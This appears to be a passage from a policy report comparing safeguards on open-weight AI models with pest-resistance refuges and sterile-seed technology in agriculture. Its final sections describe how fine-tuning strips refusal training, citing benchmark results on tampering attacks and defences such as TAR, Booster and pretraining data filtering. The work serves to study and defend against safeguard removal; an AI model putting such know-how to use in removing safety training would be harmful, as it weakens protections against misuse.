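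Several leading open-weight models now come without use restrictions. DeepSeek attached restrictions to its V3 model but released R1 under the MIT licence in January 2025. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Zhipu's GLM 5.2 also have none, and McDuff and colleagues list Alibaba's Qwen, IBM's Granite and Microsoft's Phi as families with ordinary open-source licences. They found that 12.1% of models on Hugging Face in 2025 had use restrictions, while 61.5% had open-source licences.

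The trend looked different when measured by downloads, where *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that licences with acceptable-use policies were replacing licences that allow any use. A few heavily downloaded model families can produce that result even while many developers choose MIT or Apache licences. Either way, competition discourages restrictions, because a company choosing between two similar models has a reason to pick the one whose licence needs less legal review.

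### Whether the terms survive

People who modify models on Hugging Face usually keep the parent model's licence. Laufer and colleagues found that the licence differed in 15% of 320,065 links between a parent model and its direct descendant. This figure may understate how often restrictive licences are changed, because many of the parents had permissive licences that modifiers had no reason to change. When modifiers replaced Gemma's licence, they most often chose Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which contains Gemma's restrictions. If each link had an independent 15% chance of changing the licence, about 44% of models five generations down would have kept the original licence at every step (0.85^5).

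Far more licence terms disappear when somebody builds a model into an application. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) traced models into software on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. Of the applications that used a model with an AI-specific licence, 0.4% kept that type of licence. The share was 25.3% for copyleft licences and 91.9% for permissive ones. The researchers judged that 35.5% of links between models and applications broke the model's terms.

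That last figure depends heavily on how one reads the licences. When the same researchers applied the European Commission's compatibility rules, the share in conflict fell to 3.2%. They reasonably argue that these rules miss clauses peculiar to AI licences. But AI licences typically let developers put their own code under another licence as long as they include the model's terms. Many applications also contain no weights, only a line of code that fetches the model from Hugging Face. Their developers may not be redistributing the model, and users who follow the link can still find the original licence. A missing label therefore suggests that the terms may not have reached the next person, but it is weaker evidence that anybody broke them.

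The newer study, *Don't Trust the Label*, followed 232,270 chains from training data through a model to an application. AI-specific licences were kept in 4.2% of the steps from model to application, against 39% for copyleft. StarCoder, a model for writing code, has a licence with use restrictions, and 314 of the 321 applications that used it and had a known licence dropped StarCoder's licence. Jewitt and colleagues suggest that copyleft does better because programmers have had decades of practice with it and have tools that flag conflicts. No comparable tool follows a licence from Hugging Face to GitHub. Their sample covers popular models whose makers disclose the training data, about 7% of models on Hugging Face, so the rates elsewhere could be higher or lower.

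People drop licence terms even when the terms are easy to meet. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) examined whether developers keep the simple copyright notices that permissive licences require. Where a model came with proper notices, only 5.75% of applications preserved them. Copying a notice takes a minute and costs nothing. If so few developers do even that, originators can't expect many to carry out a safety test just because a licence mentions one.

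### Models without safeguards, and the sites that host them

On 30 November 2025, the AI researcher Stephen Casper reported in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* that a search of Hugging Face for "uncensored" and one similar label returned about 7,000 models that people had tuned to lack safeguards. The count is a rough measure of how openly people discard built-in safeguards. It mixes originals with repackaged copies, misses models that don't advertise the change, and may include a few whose names only suggest that they qualify.

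10a Labs later sorted its search results with a language model, which rejected about 30% as irrelevant. The firm counted 8,164 repackaged copies in addition to the 3,471 originals. The two totals can't be used to measure change over time because the methods differ, but both indicate that there are thousands of such models on one website.

These counts allow a rough test of whether use restrictions discourage people from removing safeguards. Llama and Qwen each account for about 30% of the stripped models whose base is known, according to 10a Labs. Developers had made similar numbers of derivatives from each family by mid-2025. Llama's licence restricts harmful uses and Qwen's mostly doesn't, yet people seem to have removed safeguards from both at about the same rate. The families differ in age, size and popularity, so this comparison can't rule out a modest effect, but a large one ought to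 be visible.

Hugging Face could check licences more than it does. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues explain that the site takes the licence label it displays from the publisher's own model card, so a modifier can replace Gemma's terms with "MIT" by editing one line. Modifiers often name the parent model in the same card. *Don't Trust the Label* recommends that Hugging Face and GitHub show the parent's licence next to the new one and warn users if they conflict. That would help honest developers and take little work. The study also suggests gated access, where people must accept the terms before downloading, though a gate on the original page doesn't stop people from downloading a copy from someone else's page without accepting them.

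Hosting sites remove material when rights holders put enough pressure on them. In 2023 a Danish anti-piracy group forced the removal of Books3, a collection of 196,640 pirated books that people had used to train models. But models that their makers advertise as having no safeguards remain easy to find on Hugging Face, so the site evidently doesn't take a model down just because someone has removed its refusals.

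Stricter enforcement would have to reach the people who repackage models. 10a Labs found at least 1,055 accounts producing the originals, but three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies. One of the three, with 936 copies, has since disappeared from Hugging Face. 10a Labs doesn't say who removed it, but reports that other copies remain available. Acting against a few large repackagers would affect far more copies than pursuing a thousand hobbyists. It could also remove a lot of harmless material, because one of the three mostly converts ordinary models.

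### What would count as evidence that conditions work

Labels show only whether the terms were passed on. A better study would pick models at random from the first, third and fifth generations of a model family and ask each model's modifier whether they had received, understood and followed the terms. The researchers could then test the models. If modifiers who received a safety condition produced models with stronger refusals than similar modifiers who hadn't received it, that would be good evidence that the condition had an effect.

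Researchers could also study developers that changed licences, comparing how often people misused the versions under each licence or stripped their safeguards, and allowing for differences in popularity. DeepSeek released V3 with use restrictions and, weeks later, R1 without them. The image model Stable Diffusion went from a restrictive licence to an open one and back again.

A record of enforcement would also help. McDuff and colleagues call the tools for tracking whether people obey these licences "severely lacking", and note that no court has tested the clauses. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* had already warned in 2020 that a volunteer developer could hardly take on a large corporation. Convincing evidence would include cases where a complaint led a site to correct a label, or where a modifier restored a safeguard after a warning from the originator.

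For the SMTA, an auditor could sample restricted commercial varieties, compare their DNA with genebank material and check the matches against FAO's list of payments. Many matches without payments would point to evasion, while few matches would suggest that companies mostly avoid the shared pool.

Originators could also write conditions that are easier to check. A licence might require everyone who republishes a model to run a standard refusal test and post the score on the model card. A missing score would then be as visible as a patent application on open seed, and anyone with the weights could rerun the test to check a posted score.

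## Insect-resistant crops and the duty to plant refuges

Entomologists have spent decades measuring whether growers plant refuges and what happens to the insects where they don't. Nobody has comparable measurements of compliance with the conditions in AI model licences. The United States, India and China grew insect-resistant cotton against the same pest, but under different rules about who had to keep ordinary cotton in the fields. Comparing the three countries is the closest thing to a natural experiment on who should maintain a safeguard.

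### Why refuges slow resistance

Bt crops take their name from *Bacillus thuringiensis*, a bacterium whose proteins kill certain insects. Genetic engineers have put the genes for these proteins into cotton, maize, aubergine and other crops. When a caterpillar eats the plant, the protein attaches to receptors in its gut and opens holes in the gut cells, which swell and burst. The proteins are not toxic to people or most other animals.

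An insect with altered receptors can survive the toxin, which gives it a huge advantage in a field where every plant makes that toxin. In *Molecular Genetic Basis of Lab- and Field-Selected Bt Resistance in Pink Bollworm*, Fabrick, Li and colleagues (2023) count at least 26 cases, involving 11 species in seven countries, in which resistance has become common enough to affect pest control.

A refuge works best when resistance is recessive, meaning that an insect survives on Bt crops only if it inherits an altered copy of the gene from each parent. A carrier, which has only one altered copy, still dies.

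Suppose a million larvae hatch in a district where 5% of the crop is refuge, and one in a million is fully resistant. About 950,000 larvae hatch on Bt plants, where roughly one survives. The other 50,000 hatch in the refuge, and for simplicity we assume they all live. The resistant moth will then almost certainly mate with a susceptible one from the refuge. Their offspring are carriers, which die if they hatch on Bt plants.

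Without the refuge, only resistant insects survive. In a region with 100 million moth larvae, about 100 would survive, and they could mate only with each other, so all their offspring would be resistant.

Counting gene copies helps estimate how fast resistance builds up. If insects mate at random, one fully resistant insect in a million means one gene copy in a thousand is altered, because 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001. About 2,000 of the million larvae are carriers. The table gives the share of altered copies among survivors after one generation, starting from 0.1%.

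| Refuge | Resistance | Altered copies among survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Recessive | 0.102% |
| 1% | Recessive | 0.110% |
| None | Recessive | 100% |
| 5% | Dominant (one altered copy is enough) | 1.9% |

Cutting the refuge from 5% to 1% makes resistance build up about five times as fast at first. If resistance were dominant, about 1,900 carriers would survive on the Bt plants, and a 5% refuge would help much less. Resistant insects also tend to do worse than susceptible ones on ordinary plants, so a large enough refuge can reverse a small rise in resistance.

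The refuge has to be close enough to the insect-resistant crop for moths from the two to mate. Insects do more damage in the refuge, so a grower can save money by relying on neighbours' refuges, as long as enough neighbours plant them.

### Pink bollworm in three countries

The pink bollworm is a caterpillar that eats the seeds inside cotton bolls, where insecticide sprays hardly reach it. It feeds mainly on cotton, so other crops and weeds provide little refuge.

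The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulates Bt crops as pesticides and requires a resistance management plan for each one on the market. EPA's *Insect Resistance Management for Bt Plant-Incorporated Protectants* describes the requirements for maize that needs a separate refuge. Growers plant the refuge, but the seed company must teach them about it, use surveys and farm visits to check whether they planted it, and act if they didn't. A grower who breaks the rules two years running can lose access to the company's Bt seed.

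From 1996 to 2005, most Arizona cotton growers planted their refuges, and ordinary cotton covered more than 25% of the state's cotton land every year. *A Primer for Using Transgenic Insecticidal Cotton in Developing Countries* puts compliance at 70 to 100% of Bt fields, depending on the region. Many growers planted one ordinary row for every six to ten Bt rows. Laboratory tests in 1997 suggested that about 16% of the relevant gene copies in Arizona's pink bollworm were already altered, far more than in the example above. The estimate had a wide margin of error, and later tests never found as high a share.

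In 2006 EPA let Arizona's cotton growers stop planting refuges, because a public eradication programme was releasing large numbers of sterile pink bollworm moths. A resistant moth that mates with a sterile one produces no offspring, so the releases could replace refuges. The programme had begun in parts of Texas, New Mexico and northern Mexico in 2001. In 2018 the US Department of Agriculture declared the pink bollworm eradicated from the cotton-growing areas of the continental United States. According to University of Arizona entomologist Tabashnik (2025), the pest never developed resistance to Bt cotton in American fields.

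India approved Bt cotton in 2002 on condition that growers plant ordinary cotton on 20% of the area or in five border rows, whichever was more. Seed companies supplied 120 grams of ordinary seed with each 450-gram packet of Bt seed, but many farmers didn't plant the ordinary seed. Researchers first found resistance in insects collected in Gujarat in 2008, and it was present in two neighbouring states by 2010. A newer cotton with two toxins, on sale since 2006, was failing widely against pink bollworm by 2015. *Sustainable agriculture and GM crops*, which follows farms in Ballari district, reports massive losses to the pest in the second decade of Bt cotton.

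Farmers got most of the blame, but many of the refuge packets that companies supplied, as the rule required, contained poor seed. Down To Earth's *Study points to quality issues in Bt cotton seeds* describes germination tests on 30 hybrids. More than 75% of the Bt seed sprouted in all 30, but only nine of the accompanying refuge lots reached that rate. In other tests, some refuge packets contained Bt seed. A farmer who sowed a bad packet would have given up land for a thin stand of cotton and produced few susceptible moths.

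China never required refuges of ordinary cotton. Officials relied on other crops to serve as refuges for the cotton bollworm, but these did little for pink bollworm, which has a much narrower diet. In *Increased Frequency of Pink Bollworm Resistance to Bt Toxin Cry1Ac in China*, Wan, Huang and colleagues (2012) found that ordinary cotton fell from more than 37% of the cotton planted in the Yangtze River Valley to 16% between 2000 and 2010. They also raised pink bollworm larvae from the valley's fields on food containing the toxin, and more survived in 2008–2010 than in 2005–2007. Growers had not yet reported crop failures.

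A mandatory refuge would have been difficult to introduce. *Managing Practical Resistance of Lepidopteran Pests to Bt Cotton in China* (Quan and Wu, 2023) reports that smallholders were unwilling to set land aside and ordinary cotton fell to as little as 6%. Resistance still declined from 2011, because many growers had switched to a cheaper kind of seed.

| | Arizona | India | Yangtze River Valley |
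|---|---|---|---|
| Rule on refuges | Mandatory until 2006, under a plan the seed company had to carry out | Mandatory, with ordinary seed supplied in the packet | None |
| Ordinary cotton | Over 25% of cotton land, 1996–2005 | 6% of cotton land in 2019 | Fell from over 37% to 16%, then rose with the new seed |
| Resistance to Bt cotton | None that affected pest control | Found in 2008, widespread against both toxins by 2015 | Rose in 2008–2010, fell in 2011–2015 |

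### The refuge that came with cheaper seed

To make hybrid Bt cotton, a breeder crosses a Bt plant with an ordinary one. Every first-generation plant inherits one copy of the Bt gene and makes the toxin. First-generation seed is expensive because workers have to pollinate the flowers by hand. If the first-generation plants pollinate themselves, they produce second-generation seed, which is much cheaper.

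Each egg cell and each pollen grain from a first-generation plant has a one in two chance of carrying the Bt gene. A quarter of the second-generation seeds therefore get two copies, half get one and a quarter get none. One copy is enough to make the toxin, so three-quarters of the plants make it. The other 25% form a refuge scattered through the field, even if the grower knows nothing about refuges. Seed tests found roughly that share, according to BioTechniques' *Mix it up*.

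Wan, Xu and colleagues tracked pink bollworm resistance for 11 years at 17 sites in six provinces in *Hybridizing transgenic Bt cotton with non-Bt cotton counters resistance in pink bollworm* (2017). Resistance rose before second-generation seed became common and declined afterwards, much as their computer model predicted. Pink bollworm numbers stayed low even though more plants lacked the toxin. Fabrick and colleagues report that the insects remained susceptible at least until 2017.

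The Chinese study has no comparison group of similar districts that kept the old seed, so something else that changed around 2010 could have contributed. But the timing, the match with the model and the known genetics together are strong evidence that the additional ordinary plants were responsible.

Growers used this seed voluntarily. It cost less and apparently yielded more, and the benefit for managing resistance was accidental. Tabashnik, who worked on the study, said in *Reversing pest resistance to biotech cotton* (2017) that growers' compliance was not a worry, but that it was not yet known whether the method would work elsewhere.

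Law and contracts are one obstacle. Dominic Reisig, a professor at North Carolina State University, told BioTechniques that seed companies in other countries may not let people store seed for this purpose. A contract that protects the originator's safeguard by forbidding all downstream changes would also forbid changes that strengthen the safeguard.

The mixture isn't stable, however. If growers saved seed from a second-generation crop that had only self-pollinated, 37.5% of the next crop would lack the toxin, and the share would approach half over further generations. Resistance would be less of a problem, but growers might go back to spraying to protect the plants without the toxin. Someone therefore has to keep producing fresh hybrid seed, even if no one has to enforce refuge planting.

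### What American maize growers did

Maize growers in the United States had a similar division of duties, and seed companies reported growers' compliance to EPA every year. *Complacency on the Farm* (Jaffe, 2009) draws on four years of these reports, which Jaffe obtained for the Center for Science in the Public Interest, an advocacy group. In surveys from 2003 to 2005, over 90% of growers had a big enough refuge, and over 90% had one close enough to the Bt crop. Compliance then fell for maize protected against corn borers (caterpillars) and for maize with added protection against rootworms (beetle larvae).

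| Growers meeting the rule | 2006 | 2007 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corn-borer maize: refuge size, survey | 89% | 80% | 78% |
| Corn-borer maize: size and distance, farm visits | 96% | 91% | 86% |
| Maize with both traits: refuge size, survey | 78% | 70% | 72% |
| Maize with both traits: refuge distance, survey | 92% | 66% | 66% |
| Maize with both traits: size and distance, farm visits | 90% | 90% | 86% |

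The survey figures somewhat exaggerate the fall, because the companies switched from telephone to internet surveys in 2007, and people may admit more online than over the phone. But results from farm visits fell too, so at least part of the decline was real. Company staff and seed dealers made those visits to their own customers, which gave them a reason to be lenient. Even the high early estimates of 80 to 90% were doubtful. Buttel, Merrill and colleagues (2005) had already questioned them in *Bt Corn Farmer Compliance With Insect Resistance Management Requirements*, using polls of farmers in Minnesota and Wisconsin.

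Jaffe calculated that land out of compliance grew from 2.3 million acres in 2005 to 13.2 million in 2008, about 15% of all American maize. Over the same period, Bt varieties spread from 35% to 57% of the crop, so a grower who skipped the refuge was less likely to have a neighbour with ordinary maize. The rules had also become more complicated. A refuge for corn borers could be up to half a mile away, while one for rootworms had to be in the same field as the Bt maize or next to it.

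Penalties were rare. Company visits between 2003 and 2007 found 541 significant violations, but the companies reported cutting off only three growers. They said all the other first-time offenders had corrected the problem by the following year. GlobeNewswire's *Corn Growers Successfully Adhering to Stewardship Standards* (2007) presents the first exclusions as a sign that the programme was working. At the time, companies had to monitor compliance but lost little if it was poor. Jaffe wanted EPA to require independent inspections, discounts on refuge seed and tougher penalties for growers, and to fine companies or restrict their sales if too many customers broke the rules.

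Companies found an easier solution in bags that mix Bt and ordinary seed, so that a grower who fills the planter from one plants a refuge automatically. Most current products for the Corn Belt, the main maize region, need only 5% ordinary seed, because the plants make two or more toxins against the same pest and an insect must resist all of them to survive. In an industry survey reported by Oklahoma Farm Report (2015), the share of growers using only mixed bags rose from 18% in 2013 to 47% in 2014. Growers were already getting somewhat better at planting separate refuges. According to No-Till Farmer's *Refuge compliance report shows more compliance*, the share who planted none fell from 16% in 2011 to less than 10% in 2012.

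The drawback of mixing Bt and ordinary seed is that larvae can crawl between plants. A susceptible larva that hatches on an ordinary plant may move to a Bt neighbour and die, leaving fewer susceptible moths. A carrier may take a few bites of a Bt plant, move to an ordinary one and survive when a susceptible larva would have died. Resistance then behaves less like a recessive trait, and the refuge becomes less effective for its size. Pink bollworm larvae spend most of their lives inside bolls, so mixing works better against them than against pests that move around.

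EPA still requires maize growers in cotton-growing regions to plant a separate refuge, even if they use mixed bags. The corn earworm feeds on both crops there, so several generations can encounter Bt toxins in one season. Compliance is poor in these regions. Reisig and Heiniger (2024), in *Yield analysis and corn earworm feeding in Bt and non-Bt corn hybrids*, report that most growers don't plant the required 20% of ordinary maize, partly because they expect it to yield less. Alsdorf (2025), in *Bt Corn and Refuge*, gives the same reason. Mixed bags solved the compliance problem mainly where growers no longer had to plant a separate refuge.

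In December 2016, India's government also endorsed mixed bags of cotton seed. Down To Earth describes a plan to put 5% ordinary seed in each bag so that farmers could not avoid planting it. By then the pink bollworm was already resistant to both toxins in much of the country, and a refuge can do little once most of the surviving insects are resistant.

### How far responsibility explains the difference

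Tabashnik described the contrast between India and the United States to Courthouse News as "Same pest, same crop, same Bt proteins, but very different outcomes". The two countries also differed in many other ways, including their farms, climate and public money for pest control.

Genetics probably doesn't explain the difference. India is in or near the pink bollworm's original home, so Indian insects might have had resistance genes that American and Chinese ones lacked. Fabrick and colleagues compared resistant insects from Indian fields with American and Chinese insects bred for resistance in the laboratory. In all three countries, resistance involved the same two genes, one for each toxin. American and Chinese insects could therefore become resistant too, although resistance may have been rarer among them to begin with.

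The sterile moths can't explain Arizona's first ten years either, because the state's growers planted refuges until the releases began. In India, researchers were finding resistant insects only six years after the first legal planting, although some farmers had grown Bt cotton illegally before that. The eventual eradication in Arizona depended on a large public programme as well as on Bt cotton that still worked, so the refuge rule alone doesn't explain it.

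Farm size matters more. An Arizona grower with hundreds of acres can plant some ordinary rows without much trouble, while an Indian family with a few acres may not be able to risk a fifth of its crop. Surveys of American maize growers also found lower compliance on small farms. Refuges can still work on small farms, though. Among China's millions of small-scale growers, pests became less resistant once the refuge came with the seed.

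Indian farmers mostly grow first-generation hybrid cotton, which may also have hastened resistance. The leaves and bolls of these plants contain the toxin, but their seeds belong to the next generation, and some lack one or both Bt genes. *Segregation of Cry Genes in the Seeds Produced by F1 Bollgard® II* argues that larvae feeding on these seeds get a weaker dose, so refuges might have failed even if every farmer had planted one. The argument is plausible, but mixed seeds alone are unlikely to explain resistance in India, because many plants grown from China's second-generation seed also have bolls with mixed seeds, and resistance fell there anyway.

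Other pests have become resistant under the American rules. EPA's *Framework to Delay Corn Rootworm Resistance* explains that the agency tightened its requirements after signs of resistance in rootworms, and EPA (2021) acknowledged resistance in some moth pests of maize and cotton. Bt maize kills a much smaller share of rootworms than Bt cotton does of pink bollworms, so more rootworms survive to breed. The same division of duties can therefore succeed against one insect and fail against another. Resistance in these other pests makes the success in Arizona weaker evidence for the American rules.

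These comparisons provide strong evidence that ordinary plants in the field delay resistance, and moderate evidence that a duty on growers fails when it costs them money and nobody follows up. The evidence is much weaker that making the seed company responsible saved Arizona's cotton. No government assigned the duty at random, and no country tried two arrangements on similar farms at the same time. China's decline in resistance, the best evidence for refuges, happened without anyone being legally required to plant them.

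The evidence better supports a narrower conclusion. India required the company to supply ordinary seed and the farmer to sow it, but evidently neither had to ensure that enough ordinary cotton grew. The American rules required the company to check compliance, although its checks were often lenient. Both arrangements worked worse when compliance took extra land and effort, and second-generation cotton and mixed bags removed most of that effort. The equivalent for an AI model would be a safeguard that survives ordinary fine-tuning without any action by the modifier, if developers can build one.

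The American sanction, refusing to sell seed to growers who skip the refuge, would be hard to copy for open-weight models. It works for maize because most growers buy new seed every year. Seed companies also have a commercial reason to enforce refuges, because resistance eventually ruins their product. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model doesn't need to return to the originator. Platforms that host modified models and companies that sell computing power deal with many modifiers repeatedly, so they may be better placed than the originator to refuse service.

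## Whether a safeguard can be built so that later users cannot remove it

Mixed bags of refuge seed work because growers don't have to do anything extra, but they don't stop someone who wants to avoid the refuge. A stronger safeguard would stay in place even when people tried to remove it. Whether anyone can build one matters to both sides of the argument over originators. If such a design exists, an originator has little excuse for releasing a model without it. If no design survives modification, a duty to keep safeguards intact after release would be impossible to meet, and the law could regulate only the decision to release.

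### Terminator seeds

In March 1998 the US Department of Agriculture and the cotton seed company Delta and Pine Land received a patent on plants whose seeds can't germinate. Opponents named them "Terminator" seeds. The technical term is genetic use restriction technology, or GURT.

*Control of plant gene expression* (Oliver, Quisenberry and colleagues, 1998) describes three additions to the plant's DNA. The first is a toxin gene with a switch that turns it on only late in a seed's development. A stretch of DNA between the switch and the gene keeps the toxin off. The second is a gene for an enzyme that can cut this stretch out. The third is a gene for a repressor, a protein that stops the plant from making the enzyme.

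As long as the repressor works, the plants are fertile and the company can multiply its seed. Before selling the seed, the company treats it with a substance that disables the repressor. One version for cotton uses the antibiotic tetracycline. The seed then makes the enzyme, which cuts out the blocking stretch of DNA and connects the toxin gene to its switch. The farmer's crop grows normally because the switch stays off until the plants form seeds. Those seeds make the toxin and can't germinate.

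This could be a powerful safeguard against stray GM traits. If the insect-resistant maize in the Eastern Cape had carried it, nobody could have grown a second crop from the programme's seed. Pollen would still have drifted into neighbouring plots, but the seeds it fertilised should have inherited the active toxin gene and died. The neighbours would have lost some of their seed, and the trait would have gone no further. However, the protection depends on treating every seed successfully, because any seed the treatment missed would grow into a fertile plant and could pass on the trait.

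The technology's promoters presented it mainly as a way to protect intellectual property in foreign markets, according to *A bumpy road ahead for genetic biocontainment* (George, Danciu and colleagues, 2024). The campaign group RAFI, now called ETC Group, attacked the technology within weeks of the patent. Its *US Patent on New Genetic Technology Will Prevent Farmers from Saving Seed* (1998) points out that the patent covered all plant species, including conventionally bred ones.

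The objection was strongest for farmers in the Global South, who get most of their seed from their own harvests, relatives and neighbours. Sterile seed would be harder on them than hybrid seed, which supporters could cite as a precedent because it already gives farmers a reason to buy fresh seed every year. A farmer who can't afford new hybrid seed can still sow the old harvest and get a poorer crop, but sterile seed produces nothing. Farmers also swap seed without knowing its history, so some would have found out that theirs was sterile only when nothing grew.

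### A pledge and a recommendation

Monsanto was planning to merge with Delta and Pine Land, so it became the main target of the protests. Gordon Conway, president of the Rockefeller Foundation, which funds crop research for poor countries, raised the issue with Monsanto's board in June 1999. *Genetically Modified Crops* lists the steps the foundation's side wanted from the company, including disavowing Terminator systems, labelling, and using plant variety protection instead of patents in developing countries.

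That October, Monsanto's chief executive promised Conway that the company would not commercialise seed-sterility technology. Monsanto gave up little at the time. Shapiro (1999) explains in *Open Letter From Monsanto CEO Robert B. Shapiro* that the company did not yet own any such technology, that the patented version was at least five years from market, and that it might never work commercially. He also kept open the possibility of a different method, which would switch off only the added trait and leave the seed fertile.

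In 2000 the governments that belong to the Convention on Biological Diversity adopted a decision on genetic use restriction technologies. The decision, reproduced in the Convention's *Genetic Use Restriction Technologies (GURTs)*, recommends that countries not approve field tests until there are enough scientific data to justify them, or commercial use until strictly controlled assessments have examined the effects on ecology, farmers' livelihoods, food security and health. It also invites governments to study the containment argument, that sterile seed could limit the spread of genes.

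The text is a recommendation with conditions for lifting it, although George and colleagues, like many others, call it a global moratorium. RAFI immediately recognized that it was not a ban, and complained in June 2000 that governments had failed to ban the technology (ETC Group, 2000). The convention's members reaffirmed the recommendation at their next conference. In 2006 Canada, Australia and New Zealand proposed assessing the risks case by case, but dropped the idea after fierce opposition, according to The Western Producer's *Green groups claim victory in terminator war* (2006). India and Brazil have gone further and prohibited the technology in national law.

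Nobody has ever sold Terminator seed. Politics is part of the reason, but *Transgene Biocontainment Strategies for Molecular Farming* also mentions the extra cost and the difficulty of propagating a crop designed to be sterile. *Transgene Bioconfinement* still describes great potential for the method in plants such as poplar and switchgrass. Growers can multiply these plants without seed, so they would lose little if the seed were sterile. A new international decision looks unlikely, since Tsioumani and Rabitz (2025) find in *The De-Legalization of Novel Biotechnology Governance under the Convention on Biological Diversity* that the convention's members have been making fewer and vaguer rules on biotechnology.

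The history provides plenty of evidence about whether people will accept a safeguard like this, but almost none about whether it would last. George and colleagues report that very few products in real-world use have any built-in genetic containment, and that researchers have done little testing outside the laboratory. Companies rely on older methods, such as keeping fields far enough apart. Terminator seed failed because the mechanism that contained the trait also stopped farmers from saving seed.

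### Why trained refusals are shallow

AI developers have the opposite problem. Nearly everyone accepts their usual safeguard, which is training a model to refuse dangerous requests, but later users can remove it.

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next piece of text across trillions of tokens. The developer then trains it on a much smaller set of examples so that it answers questions helpfully and refuses some. After this second stage, a model pretrained on thousands of papers about viruses still contains what it learned from them and has only learned not to give certain answers.

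*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research that describes the result of such fine-tuning as a "wrapper" around abilities that remain underneath. Later training can therefore restore the abilities quickly, even with far less data and computing power than the original developer had. Fine-tuning for a harmless purpose can also restore them by accident.

Casper and colleagues conclude that people can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data. A developer can only hope to make this take more work. Researchers usually measure that work in training steps, each of which adjusts the model's weights slightly after it processes a small batch of examples. A safeguard that survives 10,000 steps is more tamper-resistant than one that survives 100, though the kind of data matters too.

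### Training a model to resist modification

One defence is to prepare the model for modification before release. The most direct method is to repeatedly simulate someone fine-tuning the model for harm, check how much dangerous behaviour returns, and adjust the original weights so that the same fine-tuning would achieve less. Between rounds, the developer also trains the model on ordinary material so that it does not lose useful abilities. A related method, circuit breaking, disrupts the model's internal processing of dangerous topics while trying to leave everything else unchanged.

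Developers of these defences often report that they withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training steps. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that even the best have lasted only several hundred when other researchers have tested them. The results differ partly because each team chose its own attacks and measure of success. TamperBench is a shared set of tests meant to fix this, built by a group led from the University of Waterloo and FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI security.

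The group tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering. In some, the researchers imitated a company adapting a model for ordinary work, and in others, someone who wanted to remove the safeguards. They ran 40 trials for each combination of model and tampering to find the most damaging settings. They scored the model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether it complied and how specific and convincing the answer was.

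The researchers counted a modified model only if it kept at least 90% of its original score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Without this condition, one Qwen model reached a high harm score, but its accuracy on the general test had fallen from 59% to 18%, so it would probably be of little use to a criminal.

All 21 models failed, each with a worst harm score above 0.74. For undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the worst scores were between 0.86 and 0.90. Harmless fine-tuning did much less damage than malicious fine-tuning. One Llama model averaged 0.35 after harmless training and 0.85 after malicious training.

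Five of the 21 were versions of that Llama model with defences added by other researchers. TAR, a defence that uses simulated tampering, lowered the worst score by 0.12, but it cut the model's general score from about 45% to 18% before anyone tampered with it. Most of that drop came from wrong answers, and some came from answers in the wrong format. The group itself then added seven defences to three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. Two of the defences left the Llama models scoring between 7% and 9% on the general test, and most of the harmful behaviour still came back.

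The defences did better against light tampering, with at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful examples in the data. The researchers also adjusted the settings of two defences to suit each model. Booster, which is meant to reduce the effect of harmful examples, then worked very well on one Qwen model, but the protection disappeared under full-strength tampering.

| Model | Defence | Tampering | Harm score afterwards |
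|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | None | Strongest found | 0.88 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | TAR | Strongest found | 0.76 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | Booster, default settings | Light | 0.56 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | Booster, adjusted | Light | 0.07 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | Booster, adjusted | Full strength | At least 0.82 |

Protection against light tampering is still useful. A small company might fine-tune a model on customer messages without noticing that a few of them contain harmful material, and a defence like Booster could preserve the model's refusals. But the benefit was uneven. On a Llama model, adjusting Booster's settings lowered the score under light tampering only from 0.56 to 0.41.

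The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* describes the 21 models as leading and popular. This overstates their standing, because they had at most 8 billion parameters and five were research versions of the same model. The best open-weight models are much larger, but the few larger models that the group tried were no more resistant to tampering. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters scored 0.93 after one type of tampering, compared with 0.83 for a related model with 8 billion parameters. The results are strong evidence that a determined user can remove current refusal training, and the thousands of openly published models without safeguards also support this conclusion.

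### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Hossain and colleagues tested only models that are supposed to refuse, not models that had never learned the dangerous material. The failure of all 21 is therefore little evidence about whether keeping that material out of training would work.

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one on the unfiltered text. For the others, they filtered out text about dangerous biology so that the models would contain less hidden knowledge that later fine-tuning could bring back.

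Their filter first keeps every document that contains fewer than two terms from a list of technical terms. This step takes very little computing and keeps more than 90% of the documents. A small language model then checks whether each remaining document is really about a dangerous topic. This used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the main model. The researchers also tried a stricter filter that skipped the second check and removed every document with two or more of the listed terms, about 8% of the pretraining documents.

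The researchers could not responsibly test whether the models would help someone make a weapon, so they asked about less dangerous biology that an expert in the field would know. A model can get 46% on the standard version of this test just by always choosing the longest answer, while random guessing would get 25%. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also scored each possible answer separately, so that a model couldn't compare the options.

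When the answers were scored separately, the filtered models did no better than chance, but they about matched the unfiltered model on subjects such as law, history and everyday reasoning. The researchers then trained the filtered models on biothreat-related text for up to 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens. Filtering withstood this training far longer than circuit breaking did, and the researchers reported a more than tenfold improvement over earlier defences. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore the missing knowledge, although it quickly made circuit breaking ineffective.

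Ten thousand steps is still not much training. The 305 million tokens are about one eighteen-hundredth of the 550 billion used to train the model, and each run took about 17 hours on two high-end chips. Someone with that much computing power could probably keep training for longer. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that good data could be a bigger obstacle than computing. The biology texts they used came from a research project whose datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material should be harder to assemble. This is plausible, but they acknowledge that nobody knows how the effort needed to collect such data relates to how dangerous the resulting model would be.

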